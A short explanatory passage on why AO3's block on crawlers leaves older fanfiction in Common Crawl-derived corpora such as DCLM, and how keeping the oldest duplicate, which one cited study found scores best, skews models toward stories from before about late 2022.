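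A block on crawlers applies only to future visits. Common Crawl's older archives remain available, and a corpus built from them, such as DCLM, could include any AO3 page that Common Crawl saved before the block.

Removing duplicates can also favour old text, depending on which of several nearly identical pages a developer keeps. Parmar and colleagues trained models with 2 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens and found that keeping the oldest copy gave an average test score of 60.47, compared with 59.96 for a random copy and 58.93 for the newest. A developer who follows this result would keep a story as it stood before the block, even if its author has since revised or deleted it.

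A block may therefore limit a model's knowledge of fanfiction to stories written by about the end of 2022. Those stories would still be full of the couples and nicknames of that time, so the block wouldn't weaken their pull much. Series that began later would be missing, except where fans write about them elsewhere. Developers still get wikis and forums through crawls and licences, so a model could be up to date on how fans discuss a new series but know almost none of the stories they write about it.
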